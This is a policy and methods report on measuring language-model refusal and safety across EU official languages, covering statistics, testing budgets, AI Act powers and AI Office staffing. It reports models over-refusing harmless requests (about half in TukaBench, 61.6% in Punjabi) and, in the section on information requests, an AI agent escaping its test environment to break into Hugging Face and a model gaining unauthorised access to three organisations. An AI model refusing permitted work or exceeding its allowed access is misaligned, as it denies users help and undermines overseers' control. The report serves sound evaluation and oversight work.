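Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions of a small study. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used 190 harmful requests to test whether refusal depends on which part of an English request is translated into Chinese or Spanish. Three of its four main comparisons showed differences in refusal of about 5.3 points, but none of these differences was significant after Holm's correction for six tests. A later experiment found a difference of 13.7 points, which was still significant after correction for twelve tests.

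### The same requests in both languages

If the Maltese requests are translations of the English ones, the tester can compare the two answers to each request. Some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer in any language, and comparing answers to the same request removes that source of noise.

The usual method is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose label changes between the two conditions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) explains, for its own paired comparison, that the other requests carry no information about the difference. If $b$ requests get a harmful answer only in Maltese and $c$ only in English, the test statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$.

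The table shows two invented results for 600 requests. In both, 12 requests get harmful answers in English (2%) and 30 get them in Maltese (5%).

| Invented results | Failures overlap | Failures unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in both languages | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful in Maltese only | 20 | 29 |
| Harmful in English only | 2 | 11 |
| McNemar statistic | 14.7 | 8.1 |
| p-value | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

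Only the first result would pass the corrected threshold of 0.0022, although the rates are identical.

The number of requests that pairing saves depends on this overlap. If half the requests that fail in English also fail in Maltese, the tester needs about 430 requests instead of 585, or 830 instead of 1,140 with the correction. If all of them do, about 255 are enough, or 495 with the correction. Pairing saves nothing if the failures are unrelated, as they nearly were for QwQ 32B in five large languages. Planning for 1,140 is therefore safer unless a pilot test shows a large overlap.

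RefusEU can't be used for a paired comparison because models wrote its requests separately in each language. Its 1,400 test requests per language are still enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 5% in an unpaired comparison.

Two languages can have many mismatches without one being less safe than the other. In the government institutes' joint exercise, Vij and colleagues report that answers acceptable in English but not in Cantonese were about as common as the reverse. McNemar's test would show no gap, though a user could still get a worse answer to a particular request by asking in the wrong language.

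### Repeated answers and related requests

Sending 100 requests ten times each gives less precision than sending 1,000 different requests. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but the result still depends on which 100 requests the tester chose. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited repetition would not bring it below about 6.6.

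Translations and reworded versions of a request are related too. For MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 versions as independent, and 1.62 when allowing for the shared questions. The Apertus rates in 27 languages come from many variants of the same 200 requests, so they too are less certain than they would be if every answer were independent. Underestimating the uncertainty seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical test pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

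The number of repeats needed depends on how randomly the model picks its words, which a setting called temperature controls. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, five times at each. Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, did not get the same label every time. Even at temperature 0, where the answers should be identical, 5% to 12% of requests got inconsistent labels, partly because the judge assigning the labels was inconsistent.

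For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. But Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it can change the model's behaviour. If a ministry's help desk will run the model at temperature 0.7, the tester should use 0.7 and pay for several answers per request.

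### Failures in a single category

A model can have a low average rate of harmful answers and still be dangerous in one category. Suppose a test has the same number of requests in each of 14 categories of harm, and a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the requests in 13 categories but 40% of those about suicide and self-harm. Its overall rate is 3.8%. This is a practical risk, because Friedrich and colleagues found that some models were consistently unsafe in certain high-risk categories in every language they tested.

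RefusEU has 100 test requests per language in each of its 14 categories. That is enough to reveal a 40% failure rate, but not a modest gap between languages. If the English failure rate in a category is 2%, the rate in the other language has to reach about 12% before the test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Correcting for 322 comparisons (14 categories in 23 languages) raises the 12% to about 22%. Telling 2% from 5% in every category would take about 8,200 requests per language in total, even without that correction.

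Few projects could afford that. A more realistic plan is to choose two or three categories in advance, such as self-harm and fraud for a public help desk, and test those with enough requests for a fair comparison. Results from the other categories can still help decide what to test next.

### What to report beside the unsafe rate

The next table shows invented results for a model that looks safe in Maltese only because it understands so little of the language. The last column shows results for a later version that understands more Maltese but is no more cautious.

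| Invented results for 500 harmful requests | English | Maltese | Maltese, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 | 9 | 27 |
| Refusals | 490 | 141 | 423 |
| Unintelligible or off-topic answers | 0 | 350 | 50 |
| Unsafe rate, all answers | 2.0% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe rate, intelligible answers | 2.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The first version's unsafe rate is slightly lower in Maltese than in English, but its intelligible answers are three times as likely to be harmful in Maltese. Over-refusal rates could mislead in the same way. Suppose the first version also gets 200 harmless requests in each language and refuses 10 in English and 5 in Maltese. Its refusal rate is lower in Maltese, but it might give useful answers to only 55 of the Maltese requests, compared with 190 of the English ones.

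*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Hausa, a West African language. Qwen2.5 7B had a reported refusal rate of 100% on 500 harmful Hausa requests, but the judge could only label an answer safe or unsafe, so any harmless reply counted as a refusal. The judge rated the language of 96.2% of these "refusals" as low quality, and the researchers found that the model often didn't engage with the request at all. On harmless requests, the model scored only 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness.

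Testers can check directly whether the model understood the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified what the user wanted in 99.2% of English requests, but in only 10 to 48% of requests in four lower-resource languages. The rate of harmful answers stayed at about 70% in the lower-resource languages on requests the models understood, but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on requests they did not understand. The paper treats this link as an association because it measured understanding through separate answers from the models.

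A tester should therefore publish these figures for each language:

- the unsafe rate with its confidence interval, and the number of different requests behind it
- the shares of harmless requests that the model refused and that it answered usefully
- the share of unintelligible or off-topic answers, for harmful and harmless requests separately
- language consistency
- the number of answers per request, the temperature, and how often the verdict changed
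- the share of answers cut off by the length limit

The figures for harmless requests matter because models can refuse many of them. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused about half of the harmless requests in both English and African languages, but gave off-topic answers more often in the African languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), an older Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. Distinguishing an over-refusal rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 685 harmless requests per language.

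A token limit can distort a comparison by cutting off answers, because many languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used a limit of 768 tokens and warns that this made non-English answers look less harmful. When Zhou and colleagues raised their limit from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, the share of cut-off answers from one model fell from 10% to 0.8%.

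### A budget for 24 languages

If a model answers 1,140 harmful requests once in each of the 24 official languages, it produces 27,360 answers. If four-fifths of these can be graded automatically and two native speakers each spend two minutes reading every remaining answer, the reading takes about 365 hours in total, or about 15 per language. The table varies these assumptions one at a time, except in the last row, which changes more than one.

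| Assumptions | Hours in total | Hours per language |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 365 | 15 |
| 830 paired requests instead of 1,140 | 266 | 11 |
| 700 harmless requests added | 589 | 25 |
| Four minutes per answer | 730 | 30 |
| Three answers per request | 1,094 | 46 |
| Speakers read two-thirds of the answers | 1,216 | 51 |
| 700 harmless requests, two-thirds read, four minutes | 3,925 | 164 |

Reading a fifth is optimistic, because the rule that would have caught all the judge's errors in Japanese means reading about two-thirds. Two minutes may also be too short for a long answer about self-harm or weapons. *AfriGuard* gave the people who checked its data extra time, optional breaks and safety training. None of these estimates includes training readers or settling their disagreements.

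Model fees are low by comparison. Kanepajs and colleagues paid $134.54 for their 24,000 answers, or about half a cent each. At that rate, 27,360 answers would cost about $150. They say limited resources kept them to 100 requests of each kind per language, but model fees can hardly have been the main obstacle, because even with 1,140 harmful requests per language, the fees for all five of their models would have been under $800.

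Grading answers can cost much more than generating them if the judge is an expensive model. *AfriGuard* tested refusals in only some of its models because model judges and human checks were expensive. Testers who download a public model pay for computer time instead of fees.

Translation is probably the largest expense for a first test. If a request averages 20 words, 1,140 requests in 23 languages come to about 524,000 words. At an assumed €0.10 per word, including revision by a second translator, that costs about €52,000. The cost would halve at €0.05 per word and double at €0.20, and requests of 100 words would cost five times as much. Reading the answers for 365 hours at an assumed €40 an hour would cost €14,600.

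A cheaper option is to have speakers correct machine translations. At two minutes per request, this takes 38 hours per language and costs about €35,000 for all 23. The time could vary widely. In the joint exercise, for example, a native speaker had to heavily correct machine translations into Cantonese because the software kept confusing it with Mandarin.

Testers can reuse translations for the next model, but somebody has to read every new model's answers. On these assumptions, reading costs more in total than translation from the fourth model onwards.

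With professional translation, the whole first test would cost about €67,000. The EU spends about €1 billion a year producing its laws and other important documents in 24 languages, according to a figure cited by Kanepajs and colleagues, so an EU institution could easily afford the test, but a volunteer group or a small university team might not be able to.

Skilled speakers, who are needed for both translation and reading, are the hardest resource to find. The reading takes only fifteen hours per language, but the readers have to know the language well, recognise dangerous advice and be willing to read it. Vij and colleagues list the small number of annotators as a limitation, even though government institutes ran their exercise. For Irish, a tester would have to find a translator, a reviser and two readers among only about 190,000 native speakers in the EU, though some people might do two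 of these jobs.

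## Which European bodies can carry out the tests

Anyone can download Apertus or EuroLLM and test it in Estonian without asking permission. Only a body with legal powers can make a developer run such tests, hand over the results or fix the faults. In the EU, most of those powers belong to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. But most of the people who have written safety tests in Europe's languages work outside the AI Office.

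### What the AI Act requires

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as translating, summarising and answering questions. Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which are so capable that they could do serious harm across the EU. These providers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, try to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find.

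Neither article mentions test languages. Annex XI, which lists the contents of the documentation, covers a model's tasks, size, licence and input formats, the criteria and metrics used to evaluate it, and the method for identifying its limitations. A provider could complete every item without testing the model in Maltese. A strict regulator might argue that an untested language is a limitation, but the wording does not settle this.

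The Act's language rules are mostly about paperwork. For instance, providers of high-risk AI systems have to give authorities their documents in a language those authorities can easily understand. Article 10 comes closer to a rule on testing. It requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to suit the place and setting where people will use it. For a Maltese benefits office, that data ought to include Maltese. But lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*, and a help desk that only answers general questions probably isn't high-risk.

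Most European public models also benefit from an exemption. A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep the Article 53 documentation unless the model has systemic risk. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If their licences qualify, the builders of Prelude and Apertus therefore don't have to give the AI Office safety results in any language.

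The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate of that total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For Prelude this gives 6 × 9.1 billion × 10 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³, which is one-eighteenth of the threshold.

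EUROPA, the planned model with more than 400 billion parameters, could cross the training-compute threshold. If it uses 400 billion parameters for every token, it would reach the threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than half of what Prelude was trained on. If it uses only a tenth of them for each token, as some designs do, it would need about 42 trillion. EUROPA's builders may therefore have a legal duty to evaluate its safety, and they have promised that it will support all 24 official EU languages.

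Providers can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the AI, and harmful manipulation. The chapter does not list languages to test. Under it, however, providers should run evaluations whose results reflect how the model behaves outside the test, and an English test is poor evidence about a chatbot that people use in Slovenian. The AI Office could use that clause to require testing in more languages, though a provider might reply that a model's knowledge of weapons hardly depends on the language of the question.

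The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is more explicit about language. Article 21 bans discrimination based on language, and Article 22 requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. A user who got dangerous advice in Maltese from a Commission chatbot might have a case, but would first need evidence that the English answers were safer, which neither article requires anyone to collect.

Kanepajs and colleagues proposed making this evidence compulsory. Providers of the most capable models would have to assess their models' abilities and weaknesses in different languages and report the results. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets a precedent. Very large platforms have to publish the number of their content moderators and the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language. They also have to consider regional and linguistic differences when they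 assess the risks of their services.

That law already applies to one chatbot, ChatGPT. The Commission has designated it a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), so OpenAI has to consider language when it assesses ChatGPT's risks. Public models on a ministry's website have far too few users to qualify.

A lighter rule would only require providers to disclose which languages they had tested. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety claims rest on decisions that companies don't have to disclose, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible but leave them to the companies. The taxonomy could easily include the choice of test languages. A company could still test in only seven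 languages, but the ministry in Valletta would know that Maltese was not one of them.

### What the AI Office can do about a model

The AI Office started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

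These powers are poorly suited to small public models. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, when the provider's documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risk. The provider of a small open model has few obligations, and the model isn't presumed to pose systemic risk. The Office could download the model and test it in Irish like anyone else, but it would have little legal basis for ordering the provider to fix a weakness.

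The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. In Mätzler's view, the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

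The later requests that became public concerned hacking. In the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists further questions from November, including the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. None of the published topics concerns languages, though the full questionnaires may cover more.

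Companies that build on someone else's model can now report its provider to the Office for alleged breaches of the Act, according to Agence Europe. A firm that found weak Maltese safeguards in a model could file a complaint, but it could succeed only if the weakness also breached one of the provider's obligations, which it wouldn't for most open public models.

The EU Institutional LLM is an awkward case because the Commission both built it and supervises general-purpose models. According to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, oversees AI systems used by EU institutions, and the institutions risk fines of up to €750,000. But its remit covers only the systems that officials use, such as a summarising tool, not the underlying model. A test of this model by an outside institute would be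 more credible than one by the Commission's AI Office.

### Thirty-six people or a hundred and forty

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ mainly because they count different groups. The best one comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in a reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament before the new powers took effect. She said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The other 100 or so include lawyers, policy officers and people who fund research or promote the use of AI.

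Just before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. This figure has no traceable official source. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people.

The three figures for the safety unit probably describe much the same group, counted at slightly different times and perhaps with different rules about vacancies and temporary staff. If 38 newcomers had joined, the unit would have roughly doubled, but the New York Times still put it at about 40 people at the end of September, according to Uuk. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a separate plan to hire 53 people for central enforcement and a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can try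 out AI systems under supervision.

The AI Office has grown steadily. About half a year before the first rules for general-purpose models applied, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff and called for more than 200 to implement the AI Act. The Office had 100 full-time posts in May 2025, according to Euronews (2025), and more than 125 staff that autumn, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

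Transformer found several causes for the slow pace. Advertised salaries were lightly taxed but ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while AI companies paid some engineers millions. Candidates took other jobs during a hiring process that lasted months. The Office could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, had about 250 employees by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Adviser, filling one of the posts that were empty in 2025.

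The citizenship rule helps with testing in many languages. EU officials need a thorough knowledge of one official language and a satisfactory knowledge of another, so an office with staff from many countries will have speakers of many languages, though it may have none for the smallest ones. Malta has about 0.13% of the EU's population, so an office of 140 people hired in proportion to population would have a one-in-six chance of including anyone from Malta. Small countries usually get more than their share of EU posts, but it would be expensive to have a cybersecurity specialist who speaks Maltese review a thousand chatbot answers.

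Calls for more staff have continued since enforcement began. According to AI Founders' Czech summary, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030. A team as small as the current one is likely to act on complaints instead of checking providers systematically, according to the summary. Relying on complaints would leave out users who never learn that the same question gets a safer answer in English.

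The Commission doesn't appear to have published a reply to the letter. Its closest response has been the recruitment already described and the hiring of outside contractors. Voss was still unsatisfied in autumn 2026 and told a podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be, Uuk reports.

In a different open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders in November 2026 for the capacity to verify what providers report, such as their evaluation results. As Uuk summarises the argument, the most demanding duties in the Act rest on providers' own declarations. A provider's claim to be equally safe in 24 languages would suit such checks, because an outsider can test it without inside access to the company.

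### The €9.08 million tender

The AI Office contracts out much of its testing. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It divided the work into six lots, five of them defined by type of risk. SamuelK, who works in EU procurement support, listed the budgets below in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025). The contractors' names come from their own announcements, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). "Not found" means searches did not turn up the lead contractor.

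| Lot | Budget, € million | Lead contractor | Known partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN weapons | 1.80 | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2. Cyberattacks | 2.00 | Not found | – |
| 3. Loss of control | 1.80 | Not found | – |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | Not found | FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | 1.20 | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark; academics from Leiden and Oxford |
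| 6. Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 | Not found | – |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists similar tasks for the contractors for the first five lots. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a harm could happen and what level of risk is too high. They adapt public tests and write new ones that only the Commission may see. They also draft a standard procedure for risk assessments, brief the Office on new developments, and carry out complex evaluations when asked. One example is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

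The notice does not mention languages. The detailed specifications could still require tests in several languages, and the clause on evaluations on request might let the Office order such tests later. Both announced contracts have time left, as FAR.AI's runs for three years from early 2026 and the one led by Technopolis runs to the end of 2028.

Language matters most in lots 4 and 5. A model manipulates people in the language they read, so an English test of persuasion is weak evidence about a campaign in Hungarian. Sociotechnical risks include discrimination, and a safety gap between languages could be a form of it. One member of that consortium, the Dutch research organisation TNO, is also developing GPT-NL, a public model for Dutch. This gives TNO useful experience of testing in a language other than English, but another body should assess GPT-NL.

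Money would not be the obstacle. The earlier estimate for a first test of a public model in all 24 official languages was €67,000, which is less than 1% of the tender and about 6% of lot 5.

The new tests are private to the Commission, so the lack of published multilingual results is weak evidence that the Office has none. Keeping the tests private keeps the questions out of training data, but it doesn't help the ministry in Valletta, which needs results it can read or a test it can run.

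### Where the speakers and methods are

France has the most direct experience among the EU's governments. Its institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, graded the French answers in the ten-language joint exercise. The French government set up INESIA in 2025 without creating a new agency, by bringing together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer-science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government team of digital experts. Other countries could copy this arrangement, because it mostly uses people the state already employs. However, it is easy to find staff who speak French, and the exercise included no official EU language besides French and English.

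Among the EU's public institutes with published refusal tests, NASK has worked on the most EU languages. Its RefusEU data covers 12 of them, and its researchers have also tested Polish models and guard models. But the RefusEU sample was checked in English translation, so the project shows that NASK can generate and run tests in Latvian, not that it has Latvian readers. NASK also runs Poland's hotline for illegal online content, where staff already know how to handle disturbing material. Universities and translation services would have to develop that skill.

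INSAIT in Sofia has tested in Bulgarian. Together, NASK, INSAIT and the French institute have published safety tests in 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. The other 11 are Croatian, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Irish, Maltese, Romanian and Swedish. The Apertus developers have tested in all 11, but they are outside the EU and were testing their own model.

The Commission's translation department has speakers of every official language and organised EU MMLU. Its translators could prepare requests in Irish and Maltese and read the answers, given training and the right to refuse. They would be a poor choice to grade the EU Institutional LLM, because their department built it. The European Parliament and the EU's Court of Justice also employ translators and could lend some to grade that model.

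The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has worked with multilingual text for decades. It published JRC-Acquis, a collection of EU law in more than 20 languages that researchers use to train translation software. It also hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps to enforce the Digital Services Act. This experience makes the Joint Research Centre suited to building a common test set, even if it has not tested model refusals.

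The expertise for Catalan, Basque and Galician is in Spain. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center builds language models, and HiTZ has published Basque and Galician versions of other tests. Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA, is based in A Coruña, in Galicia, so it should easily find Galician readers.

Every member state also has national authorities to supervise AI systems on its own market. The ministry's help desk would fall under Malta's authorities, while the model inside it would fall under the AI Office. The Act requires national authorities to have enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, which is a lot to ask of a country as small as Malta. To help them, the Commission has to designate testing centres that can advise national authorities and test products for them. Countries can also call on members of the Scientific Panel, independent experts whose role, as the European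 Commission describes it, is to link the AI Office with the scientific community.

The AI Office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under the Act, they must have expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work carefully and objectively. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements to further rules. The code of practice expects providers' outside evaluators to know the risk in question and to have experience of testing models. Neither set of criteria includes languages, but adding them would be simple. For example, an evaluator who reports on safety in Lithuanian should have to state what Lithuanian speakers did in the evaluation and how many answers they read.

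The table lists legal powers beside published work. A body marked "unknown" may still have speakers and unpublished tests, and the Commission's translators certainly speak the languages.

| Body | Legal power over models or systems | Technical staff | Languages in published safety tests | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Documents, evaluations, corrections and fines | Over 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical | No separate results found; the EU took part in the joint exercise | 2026 |
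| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems used by EU institutions | Unknown | Unknown | 2026 |
| National authorities | AI systems in their own country | Unknown | Unknown | 2026 |
| France's institute | None | Unknown | French | 2026 |
| NASK | None | Unknown | 12 official languages | 2026 |
| INSAIT | None | Unknown | Bulgarian and German | 2026 |
| Joint Research Centre | None of its own | Unknown | Unknown | 2026 |
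| Commission's translation department | None | Translators for 24 languages; number of engineers unknown | Unknown | 2026 |
| Apertus developers | None | Unknown | 60, including all 24 official ones | 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None in the EU | About 90 | Unknown | 2025 |

The shortage of staff is clearest at the AI Office, which by most accounts except the Commission's has too few people for its existing duties. The EU does employ people who read Irish and Maltese professionally, but no published safety test shows that any of them has graded a model's answers.

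### Dangerous models or public models first

The AI Office has about 40 specialists, so it has good reasons to start with the most powerful commercial models. A model that helps someone build a weapon or breaks into a hospital's network could do irreversible damage, and the incidents of summer 2026 showed that models could already attack outside organisations. Even with these models, the Office has struggled to keep up. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in, according to the New York Times report that Uuk relays. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would occupy still more specialists.

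Concern for speakers of small languages can lead to the same priority. Far more people in Malta probably use ChatGPT than will ever use a public model, so testing ChatGPT in Maltese first might protect more Maltese speakers. The AI Office also has power over OpenAI and could press it to fix any problems the test found.

The first reason to test public models is that people who need a ministry's advice can't choose its chatbot. Public builders also have smaller safety teams than OpenAI or Google and do less safety training. The measured safety gap between languages has nearly disappeared in most leading closed models, but not in several open ones. If the EU pays for a model because commercial ones neglect Estonian, it should test the model's safety in Estonian rather than rely on English tests.

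How much these priorities conflict depends on whose time the tests would take. Most of the hours in a multilingual refusal test go to translating requests and reading answers. This work requires people who know languages such as Maltese, not experts on cyberattacks, and the AI Office's engineers would do none of it. One engineer working full-time on the technical side would be about 2.5% of the safety unit. That would still reduce a small team's capacity for other work, and the engineer would be better placed in NASK, the Joint Research Centre or a university.

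If testing were left entirely to 24 national institutes, each with its own requests and its own idea of harm, nobody could tell whether a model was safer in Finnish than in Greek or the Finnish graders were more lenient. This happened on a small scale in the joint exercise, when an English and a French annotator disagreed about almost identical answers. Somebody has to maintain the common requests, train the graders and publish the results in one format. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations, and a shared test set would be a modest first step.

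Because the EU funds public models, it also has a power over them that it lacks over commercial ones. Without any change to the AI Act, a call for research proposals or a grant of computer time could require builders to publish safety results in every language they claim to support. EUROPA is the obvious first candidate, because if the condition were agreed before the model is finished, its builders would have time to train it to refuse harmful requests in the languages where tests show that it doesn't.
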